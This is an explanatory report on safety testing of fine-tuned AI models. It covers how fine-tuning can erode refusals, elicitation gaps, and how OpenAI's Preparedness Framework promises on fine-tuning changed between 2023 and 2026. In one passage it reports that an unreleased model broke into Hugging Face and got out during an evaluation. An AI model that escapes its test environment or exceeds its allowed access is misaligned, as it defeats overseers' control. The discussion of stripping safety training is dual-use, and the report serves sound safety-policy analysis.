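# Safety testing of fine-tuned frontier models: what a rule limited to released weights covers and leaves out

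## Parent models, fine-tuned versions and released weights

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test a new model before release to find out whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. People often end up using a different model, though, because anyone with the right access can fine-tune the original, that is, train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This produces a new model that may behave differently. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds nothing alarming, and in April a software company trains it further on several thousand hospital letters so that it can draft new ones. The March result describes the original model and may not hold for the software company's version.

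Strictly speaking, it describes only the parent model, which the developer tested and the software company started from. How well it also describes the fine-tuned version depends on what the extra training changed, which can be a lot even when the only intended change was to the style of a letter. *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a repair for this problem, reports that fine-tuning models from five families on ordinary tasks raised their average attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful test requests that a model goes along with, from 32.21% to 39.91%. The rate rose often, but not in every case. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the same loss of safety where the training data contains nothing harmful. Their safety scores also shifted surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a single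 test of the April model would be an unreliable guide too.

The developer of a popular model could not test every derivative of it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of just four small open models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

### How a model gets its weights, and how fine-tuning changes them

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. A program feeds in text, compares the model's output with what it should have been, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model or continue training it from where the developer stopped.

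The developer's own training has two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training turns this general text predictor into a useful system, such as an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous ones. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

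Fine-tuning a finished model uses the same methods as post-training, on a smaller scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader and needs no example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains that the grader, a program the customer defines, scores each answer the model tries, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader for programming might run the code and check whether it works.

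Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the fine-tuned version runs on W₀ + AB. If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, full fine-tuning trains d_out × d_in numbers, while an adapter of rank r trains only r × (d_out + d_in) (*LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, 2025). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.4%. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the share at roughly 1% for a 7-billion-parameter model with matrices of that size.

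*Reasoning Beyond Limits* also reports that full fine-tuning learns changes with a rank 10 to 100 times greater than the usual adapter allows, and does substantially better on target tasks such as programming and mathematics. An evaluator who uses a small adapter to draw out a dangerous skill may therefore get weaker results than someone with more hardware would. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes evidence that models fine-tuned with adapters stay closer to what they learned in pretraining than fully fine-tuned models do. Adapters also make it easy to create many versions of a model. Users can combine several on one parent or switch between them from task to task, as *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) notes, and a test of the parent alone does not exactly describe any of these combinations.

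Fine-tuning can take very little data or money. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model, a practice called distillation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's own service.

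These figures are for inexpensive fine-tuning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise even to run, let alone to fine-tune, and they expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The amount of training needed also depends on its purpose. Ten examples can be enough to stop a model from refusing requests, but that doesn't mean ten would be enough to teach it virology.

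The term "base model" regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means the product of pretraining, before anyone has trained it to follow instructions or to refuse requests. In OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, it means whatever model a customer's training job starts from, which can be a finished commercial model or one the customer has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses the term in both senses. A safety claim such as "we tested the base model" could therefore refer to a pretrained model that no customer will use or to the product on sale. "Parent model" avoids the ambiguity because it means the model that someone fine-tuned to make a given version, whatever training it had already had.

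### What a capability test measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it will agree to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, roughly, if it can give a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with what the novice could have done using the tools available in 2021.

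No one can observe that directly, so OpenAI uses indirect tests. Experts write questions about the stages of producing a weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and the company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, but if the group concludes that the model has reached the threshold, leadership may not release it without safeguards that reduce the risk enough. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users do with it, and limiting access to people the company trusts.

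A model that refuses every question about pathogens would score zero even if it knew the answers. OpenAI therefore runs these evaluations on a version that almost never refuses. Many developers call such a version "helpful-only". It exists for testing and is not sold.

In the earlier example, with invented numbers, the developer has set 70% as the worrying score, and the refusal-free variant scores 55% in March. Fine-tuning can then cause two separate problems. A biotechnology firm might train the model on laboratory protocols and raise the score to 75%, so that the capability finding no longer holds. Or the hospital-letter company might leave the score at 55% but erode the model's refusals without noticing. The capability finding then still holds, but the model has lost a safeguard. At 55%, that loss may matter little for the risk of biological weapons. It would matter a great deal if the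 March score had been 80% and trained refusals had been a main reason for allowing the release.

### Three things that "testing fine-tuned models" can mean

A promise to test fine-tuned models can refer to quite different kinds of work, and people who argue about such promises do not always have the same kind in mind.

Testers may fine-tune a model to measure the parent. They take the March model, train it heavily in the dangerous field, run the biology questions again, and treat the new score as an estimate of what a determined person could get out of the parent. They don't intend anyone to use the fine-tuned version. The purpose is to narrow the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what a given user could obtain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as necessary for models whose weights anyone can download, because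 a worst-case assessment has to include the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Other tests measure whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. The tester sends the model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it, then compares the refusals. The *SafeGene* figures come from a test of this sort. The training data may be hostile, to imitate an attacker, or ordinary, to imitate the hospital-letter company. Tse and colleagues list both the deliberate removal of safety features and their accidental erosion as risks of open models. A poor result shows that the safeguards are brittle, but it doesn't show whether the model contains dangerous knowledge.

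Another reason to test a fine-tuned version is that people are going to use it. In that case the test is of the April model itself, with its own data and users. OpenAI does something like this for customers who fine-tune on its computers. When a job finishes, the company checks the new model in 13 categories of content, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. This checks what the model is willing to produce, so a customised model could pass even if it had moved closer to a capability threshold. For versions that OpenAI makes itself, the *Preparedness Framework* relies largely on the parent model's classification. If the parent was below the High threshold, the level in the biology example, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

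Testing a parent model can partly replace testing its fine-tuned versions. If specialists have trained the parent as hard as they can on dangerous biology and it still falls well short of the threshold, a version fine-tuned on hospital letters is very unlikely to cross it. This inference is less reliable if the specialists could have trained the model more effectively. It also does not cover fields they did not try, or the model's refusals, which training on the letters may have weakened.

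The distinction also applies to the wording of safety frameworks. A coverage clause determines which models or changes a developer must test, and a method clause determines how hard and by what means. Fine-tuning a parent to measure it falls under method, while testing the hospital's letter-writer falls under coverage. The wording OpenAI adopted in April 2025, which gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released", is part of the method clause.

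### Who can fine-tune a frontier model

All of this assumes that somebody can make the April model, and anyone can when the weights are openly released. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot observe what people do with them or trace misuse back to its source, as Tse and colleagues stress. It also cannot take the weights back. Websites that host models can delete copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

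In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training data, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to the finished version without receiving its weights. The developer holds the data and the model throughout and can end the arrangement, as OpenAI is now doing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned versions will run only until OpenAI retires the parent model. OpenAI has set that date at 23 October 2026 for versions made from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

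The models these customers could fine-tune barely counted as frontier models in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example of a model open to fine-tuning, but OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only three models, all from the older GPT-4.1 family. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that verified organisations could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI will shut that model off on the same October date.

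Developers also adapt models themselves, for their own products or for a client, and can choose who receives the adapted versions. In *Autonomous Threat*, Conger reports that OpenAI gave a cybersecurity model to a limited group of organisations before offering it more widely, and that Google released one to a small group of testing partners.

| Who fine-tunes | How they reach the model | Who sees the training data | Can the developer withdraw access? |
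|---|---|---|---|
| The public, after an open-weight release | They download the weights | Whoever does the fine-tuning, and anyone they choose to show | No; hosting sites can delete copies, but others remain |
| Customers of hosted fine-tuning | They upload data, and the developer trains and runs the version | The customer and the developer | Yes, by blocking a version, closing the service or retiring the parent |
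| The developer, for itself or a client | It already holds the weights | The developer, and the client if the client supplies the data | Yes, unless it hands over the weights |
| A thief | They copy the weights without permission | The thief | No |

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, and may have a more capable model, since closed models are on average ahead of open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and says that some of the necessary protections, such as securing the supply of hardware, will probably take years.

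## How OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models changed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. In the first version, the company promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for dangerous work. In the second, the description of the testing method mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the weights will be released. The wording matters because the framework is voluntary and outsiders see little of the testing, so they have little else to hold the company to.

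### The promise of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive with little human help. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without safeguards and once with them. The promise about fine-tuning applies to the rating without safeguards.

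OpenAI wanted that rating to reflect the "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the danger being tested. It would therefore run its evaluations on the parent model, with the best prompts it could write, and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (the way someone could use the model for harm). For biological weapons, testers would train a copy of the model on the relevant biology and score it without safeguards. OpenAI made no exception for models whose weights would stay private.

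If a model scored "high" without safeguards, OpenAI would tighten security against theft of the weights and would not release the model until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium". It made sense to base the security decision on a fine-tuned version, because a thief who had the weights could do the same fine-tuning as the testers.

The promise was much vaguer about how much fine-tuning to do. OpenAI specified no amount of data, computing power or time, so an afternoon's training on a few hundred examples would have met the wording, as would months of work by specialists. Earlier in the same document, OpenAI also counted tailored prompts among the "enhancements" that could bring out a dangerous skill, and a tester who read only that passage might have thought prompts were enough. The "not only" and "but also" in the later passage make that reading less plausible. At least one outside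 reader understood OpenAI to be promising actual fine-tuning. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a process of fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities and then testing the fine-tuned model with and without safeguards.

This promise covered worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI would do itself to measure the parent model, and never extended to versions fine-tuned by customers. OpenAI also committed to repeating its evaluations before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included every time "effective compute", roughly the computing power spent on training adjusted for better methods, more than doubled. But OpenAI set no rule for what should happen when it let customers fine-tune a model, so the software company with its hospital letters could have gone ahead in 2024 without triggering any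 part of the framework.

### How version 2 treats a closed model

In the second version, OpenAI says it aims to approximate the full capability that an adversary could get out of the model it is about to release. The adversary OpenAI assumes depends on the danger, and could be a novice trying to make a known pathogen, for example. Testers use the strongest available settings, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the best scaffolds they can get (software around the model that lets it use tools, plan and try again). OpenAI adds that testers should adjust these measures to the level of access it expects people to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

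A closed model therefore still gets a demanding test. Making the refusal-free variant may even take some extra training, but for a different purpose from the training OpenAI described in 2023. It gets the model to answer questions about viruses and does not try to teach it virology. In the invented example from the previous section, the refusal-free variant scored 55%, below the 70% that would be worrying. A tester following version 2 could stop there if the weights were to stay private. Under the 2023 wording, the tester also had to find out whether training in biology could push the score to 75%.

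How much OpenAI gave up depends partly on how one reads "e.g." The broader reading, which fits the sentence better, treats what follows as one example of a general rule that testers should match their effort to the access people will have. A customer who can use hosted fine-tuning has more access than someone typing into ChatGPT, so the rule seems to call for some fine-tuning during testing in that case too. On a stricter reading, OpenAI committed itself only to the one case it named. The broader reading would be hard to enforce because OpenAI wrote that testers "should" tailor their measures and let them decide how.

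The change may also affect how well OpenAI protects its models from theft. OpenAI still requires stronger security for any model that reaches the High threshold, but whether a model reaches it now depends on a test fitted to expected access, which would not normally include theft. Unless the company's threat model for a given danger includes someone who steals the weights and retrains them, the security decision may rest on a weaker test than the one OpenAI described in 2023. Critics of the new wording have mostly focused on release, so this consequence is easy to miss.

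OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, and it promises to account for the uncertainty. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound. It argues that a company can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of what better elicitation would have found. Version 2 contains no such buffer. For a closed model that nobody has fine-tuned, the buffer would have to cover whatever fine-tuning might add.

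### When a change brings a new assessment

Version 2 also has a coverage clause in its section on testing scope, which OpenAI expanded. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. (A Safeguards Report sets out how harm could come about and how well the planned protections work.) OpenAI's examples include a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning" or releasing the weights.

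This clause would have covered the decision to open hosted fine-tuning for a model, which the 2023 text did not cover. But it applies only if the change makes the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". If OpenAI opened fine-tuning for a model that had scored far below every threshold, it could decide that the old reports still applied and do no new testing. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of OpenAI leaders that reviews test results, decides unclear cases.

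If the group decides that a new assessment is due, the model goes through a set of automated tests. The coverage clause does not specify which version of the model to test, so the testers have to go back to the "level of expected access" in the method clause. On the stricter reading, a new assessment prompted by hosted fine-tuning could consist of rerunning the old tests on the parent model, which would be odd because the parent has not changed.

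OpenAI's footnote, introduced in the previous section, covers only models that OpenAI itself distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less precise weights to save memory). It excludes customers' versions and versions of a parent model that has reached the High threshold. Under the footnote, the versions it covers "will ordinarily not require" "additional safety measures", a phrase that could include testing or refer only to safeguards and security.

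The exception to the footnote is hard to apply because OpenAI will look again if it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly, but testing is the usual way to find that out. The same problem affects another example in the coverage clause, which includes incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" increases. Cheap automated tests could solve it if OpenAI routinely ran them on every version. But the company promises them only for covered models, and the tests would help decide whether a version is covered.

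In version 2, OpenAI also lists fine-tuning access, rate limits and access to weights among the conditions it can vary by user as a safeguard. So it could keep a capable model available for ordinary use but let only trusted customers fine-tune it. The earlier text had nothing like this either.

The table compares the two versions with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties.

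| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI fine-tune a closed model for a dangerous field in order to test it? | Yes | Not stated; effort depends on expected access | Not mentioned |
| And a model whose weights it will release? | Yes, under the same general rule | Yes, as the example of fitting tests to access | Not mentioned |
| Will it test a version without refusals? | Yes, without any safeguards | Yes, with a negligible rate of refusals | Not mentioned |
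| Does opening fine-tuning to customers lead to a new assessment? | Not mentioned | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Not mentioned |
| What about versions that OpenAI makes itself? | Repeat tests to catch any non-trivial change in capability | Ordinarily no additional safety measures if the parent was below High | For models under EU law, update the model report if further post-training materially changes capabilities |

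### Steven Adler's complaint and the change log

The day after OpenAI published version 2, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the revision had divided AI safety and security experts. Most of the critics they quoted focused on OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework or on a new clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the narrower promise on fine-tuning, accusing the company in a post on X of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that the update had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

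Adler was right about closed models. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune them for dangerous fields and test the results, and it no longer makes that promise. But Goldman and Kahn's summary of the criticism, that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models", is too broad. OpenAI still names fine-tuning as the way to test a model whose weights it will release, and it had never promised to test the models that customers fine-tune.

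The charge that OpenAI made the change "quietly" is a separate one, about disclosure, and can be checked against the change log at the end of version 2. The log lists twelve changes, none of which mentions fine-tuning. The closest is the sixth, in which OpenAI claims to "provide more detail" on its approach to elicitation and to consider a range of techniques for testing a version that approximates "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". A reader who knew the old text well might notice the word "expected" and compare the two versions. Other readers would learn that OpenAI had explained its testing more fully, but not that it had made a general commitment conditional.

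The log's omission of fine-tuning is conspicuous because OpenAI was quite open about other things it had dropped. In the log, OpenAI says that it removed persuasion from the framework and gave a lower priority to safety drills, which are rehearsals for an emergency. It also says it was "flawed" to rerun the capability tests on a model with safeguards in place and treat a lower score as proof that the safeguards worked, as it had done before. OpenAI did introduce the list with the words "key changes include", so it never claimed that the list was complete.

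The twelve changes in the log leave out other reductions too. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In version 2 it promises to bring in outside evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants it and if suitable testing is available. OpenAI also dropped its rule about testing again whenever effective compute more than doubles. These omissions make it less likely that OpenAI was trying to hide the fine-tuning change in particular. They also mean that Adler's complaint applies more widely than he may have intended, since someone who relied on the log would have missed several weakened promises.

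OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, does not mention fine-tuning either. Neither document gives a reason for the change, and Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from the company to Adler's criticism. In the announcement, OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated evaluations that keep up with faster releases. Training a separate version of each model for each danger would be slow and would need specialists every time. This would explain the new wording, but it is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

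OpenAI may have a fuller explanation on file. Its 2023 rules required any team that wanted to change the framework to send the Safety Advisory Group a written case, with a summary of the evidence for and against. If OpenAI followed that procedure, someone there wrote down why it should stop promising to test fine-tuned closed models. Publishing that document would answer Adler better than a longer change log. Under version 2, the group still reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI no longer specifies that the group should receive evidence on both sides.

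### Whether OpenAI had kept the promise

The change matters less if OpenAI was not running these tests in the first place, a possibility Adler raised before the revision. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable and great" and described it as the only company that had committed to testing task-specific versions, which are trained to show how far someone could push a model towards a dangerous ability such as designing a new bioweapon. But after going through the publicly available reports, he was not sure that OpenAI was following through. He wanted every leading company to do such tests, and he suggested smaller improvements for companies unwilling or unable to do them.

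AI Lab Watch made a stronger claim than Adler, who found too little evidence that OpenAI had kept the promise. Its review quotes the 2023 sentence about fine-tuned versions and says that OpenAI "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part", without setting out the evidence at that point. A company can run a test and leave it out of its public report, especially if the test shows how to make a model more dangerous. But the promise was public, and OpenAI was responsible for showing that it had kept it.

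One reader of Adler's post, Daniel, recalled that when his team was starting work on tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022, he told colleagues the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He wrote that everyone agreed it would, but that almost three years later it was still not the norm. Another reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model usually does not exist yet at release, because people go on building better scaffolds around it. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes already have a specialised version in-house and do not seem to test that one either.

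If Adler's suspicion was correct, version 2 brought the text closer to what OpenAI was already doing. AI Lab Watch makes the same argument about the promise of independent audits, which it also accuses OpenAI of ignoring, and calls the replacement "weaker but more honest". That description could also fit the new wording on fine-tuning. In that case, the number of tests might not have changed, and the loss is that critics can no longer ask OpenAI for the results of tests it had promised.

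### Which versions the published reports describe

For most major models, OpenAI publishes a system card that describes how it tested the model and what it found. The card for o1, a reasoning model released while the 2023 promise was in force, shows how OpenAI handled small differences between versions. The company ran its Preparedness evaluations on a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before training ended. The released version had slightly more post-training to improve how it followed instructions and formatted answers. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same.

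OpenAI wrote the same inference from parent to descendant into its footnote a few months later. It seems reasonable for a change of this kind, since better formatting is unlikely to teach a model how to grow a virus. But that judgement depends on OpenAI's own description of the extra training as incremental, which outsiders could not check.

Deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports, had much more specialised training. According to its system card, *Deep research*, OpenAI created new browsing datasets that taught the model to search, click through pages, run calculations in Python and combine information from many websites. OpenAI assessed this task-specific version separately before launch and gave it its own safety report, but the task was one that ordinary customers wanted done. Some of the model's skills would also help someone with bad intentions, but the assessment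 shows how risky deep research itself was, not how good a model could get if trained on a dangerous subject.

More recently, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release at OpenAI's invitation and had access to several checkpoints. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for two versions, the checkpoint that represented the launch candidate and a "railfree" variant of it, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model. The tests included one on virology and one on molecular biology. This matches what version 2 prescribes for a closed model, which is to remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. The report gives no results for a version of Sol that had first been trained on virology.

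OpenAI carried out worst-case fine-tuning on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them, so in that case it followed the example in its own method clause.

In the same week as version 2, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, as Goldman and Kahn note. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told them that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models. This matters especially for fine-tuning, because the only models that OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning belong to the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI may well have tested these models, but it launched them without publishing a safety assessment, so customers and outside researchers had no published baseline to compare a fine-tuned version with.

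### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has its own risk tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and a more tentative approach to harmful manipulation. The word "fine-tuning" does not appear in it.

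Two passages come close. In one, OpenAI commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. This resembles the idea of expected access in version 2, but it applies to safeguards, not to how models are tested. The other passage covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". Fine-tuning by OpenAI would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a customer's fine-tuning would, since the customer changes a copy and the model that OpenAI reported on stays the same.

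OpenAI also says it may run lighter evaluations from time to time, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These checks could detect the effects of fine-tuning early, but OpenAI does not commit to running them or describe what they consist of.

In other respects the document partly answers the criticisms of 2025. OpenAI repeats that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and now adds that it builds in "appropriate safety margins". It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is a form of the buffer that AI Lab Watch had asked for, but OpenAI does not say how large the margin is or whether it allows for what fine-tuning could add.

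In a commitment that bears directly on Adler's complaint, OpenAI also said it will record material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* in a changelog, with its justification for each, and publish them within 30 days. If a similar rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to decide whether conditional testing of fine-tuned versions was a material change and, if so, give its reasons. But the rule covers only the new document. When it announced that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the clauses on fine-tuning remained in the document with the weaker rule on explaining changes.

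### The revision announced in August 2026

Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. In July, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, the library of AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two levels in version 2. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

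OpenAI rewrote both the method and the scope of its testing rules in April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023, which is wrong for those rules. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra may have reached that level first.

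The measures OpenAI has announced so far concern the period before release. It now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It will extend alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, to more stages of development. The revised framework is meant to combine these safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement does not cover customer fine-tuning or tests of fine-tuned versions.

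The new controls could still affect such tests. To find out how dangerous Astra might become in the wrong hands, OpenAI would have to train a copy of it for cyberattacks and then let the copy use tools. The company's strictest security rules now cover all work involving Astra and every other cyber-related workload. In August, many of these workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. Worst-case fine-tuning has become slower and more expensive for the models where the results would matter most. OpenAI also has good reason to be careful with such fine-tuning after the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model involved got out during an evaluation.

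OpenAI gave no date for the revised framework, and no new version appears to have come out by autumn 2026. Until one does, the company's rule on fine-tuning models to test them remains the bracketed example from April 2025.

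## Fine-tuning as a way to find out what a model can do

Under OpenAI's current rule, testers match their effort to the access people will have to the model, with fine-tuning given as the example for released weights. A tester who skips fine-tuning on a closed model might miss almost nothing or a result that would have stopped the release. Which is more likely depends on the model and the skill being tested, and researchers have only partly measured it.

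### The elicitation gap

Write S for a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. Write A for the set of modifications open to a particular user, given that user's access and budget. A modification can be a better prompt, a tool, a scaffold, a round of fine-tuning, some combination of these, or no change at all. What matters for safety is the best score this user could reach:

C(A) = max S(a), over every modification a in A

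If the developer reports a score of S₀, the elicitation gap for that user is C(A) − S₀.

More access can only enlarge A. A customer with hosted fine-tuning can do everything an ordinary user can and also train the model. Someone who holds the weights can do all of that and also train in ways the hosted service would block. The maximum therefore cannot fall, but it may not rise, because the new options may be no better than good prompting. This argument assumes that the budget is fixed and that the user can afford to run the model. The largest open models are expensive to run, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, so downloading one may add no usable options for someone with little money.

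Testers try only one or a few of the possible modifications. The best possible score is at least as high as the one they reach, which is why OpenAI calls a single round of elicitation a "lower bound". That score is a lower bound for users only if they could do what the testers did. A company that uses specialists and a large computing budget may get more out of a model than a novice ever will. Noise can also push a reported score too high, for example when testers try fifty set-ups on a short test and publish the best result.

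The set A also grows after release, as people invent new techniques. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure these improvements in computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a later technique raises its score. They estimated the compute C′ that would have produced the same score without the technique, and called the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. Most techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, 1% of which is $500,000.

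One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used for Toolformer's original training. But asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, so even in 2023 methods that needed no training were strong competition for fine-tuning.

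Davidson and his co-authors took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. The figures are also dated, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release. The scores developers report therefore already include much of what counted as a later gain in 2023. The proposed remedy is less dated. It was a safety buffer, much like the one AI Lab Watch later asked of OpenAI, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered hazardous.

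### Four conditions for the same test

Testers can give a model the same questions under different conditions. The scores in this table are invented, and the developer's threshold is 60%.

| Condition | What the testers run | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | The model as customers will get it, refusals included | 35% |
| Refusal-free variant | A version that answers harmful requests | 50% |
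| Refusal-free variant with tools and scaffolds | The same version with, for example, a web browser and a scaffold | 55% |
| Version fine-tuned for the field | The same again, after training on the dangerous subject | 64% |

Only the last score is above the threshold. A tester who stopped at the third condition would report 55% and conclude that the model could safely be treated as below the threshold. That conclusion is wrong for someone who will have the weights and can afford the training, because the report understates what they can get from the model by at least 9 points. A user who has only a chat window and the developer's tools, but is good at getting around the model's refusals, may get no higher than 55%, so the report is accurate for them. OpenAI's rule works in this example as long as every user is of that second kind. It stops working if someone steals the weights, or if the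 developer lets customers fine-tune the model and does not test again.

Running all four conditions also helps show where the gain came from. If a developer publishes only the scores of 35 and 64, readers may attribute the whole 29-point rise to training in biology, when 15 points came from removing refusals and 5 from tools. Only the 9 points from biology training bear on whether a refusal-free variant with good tools would have been enough.

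### What the extra training adds

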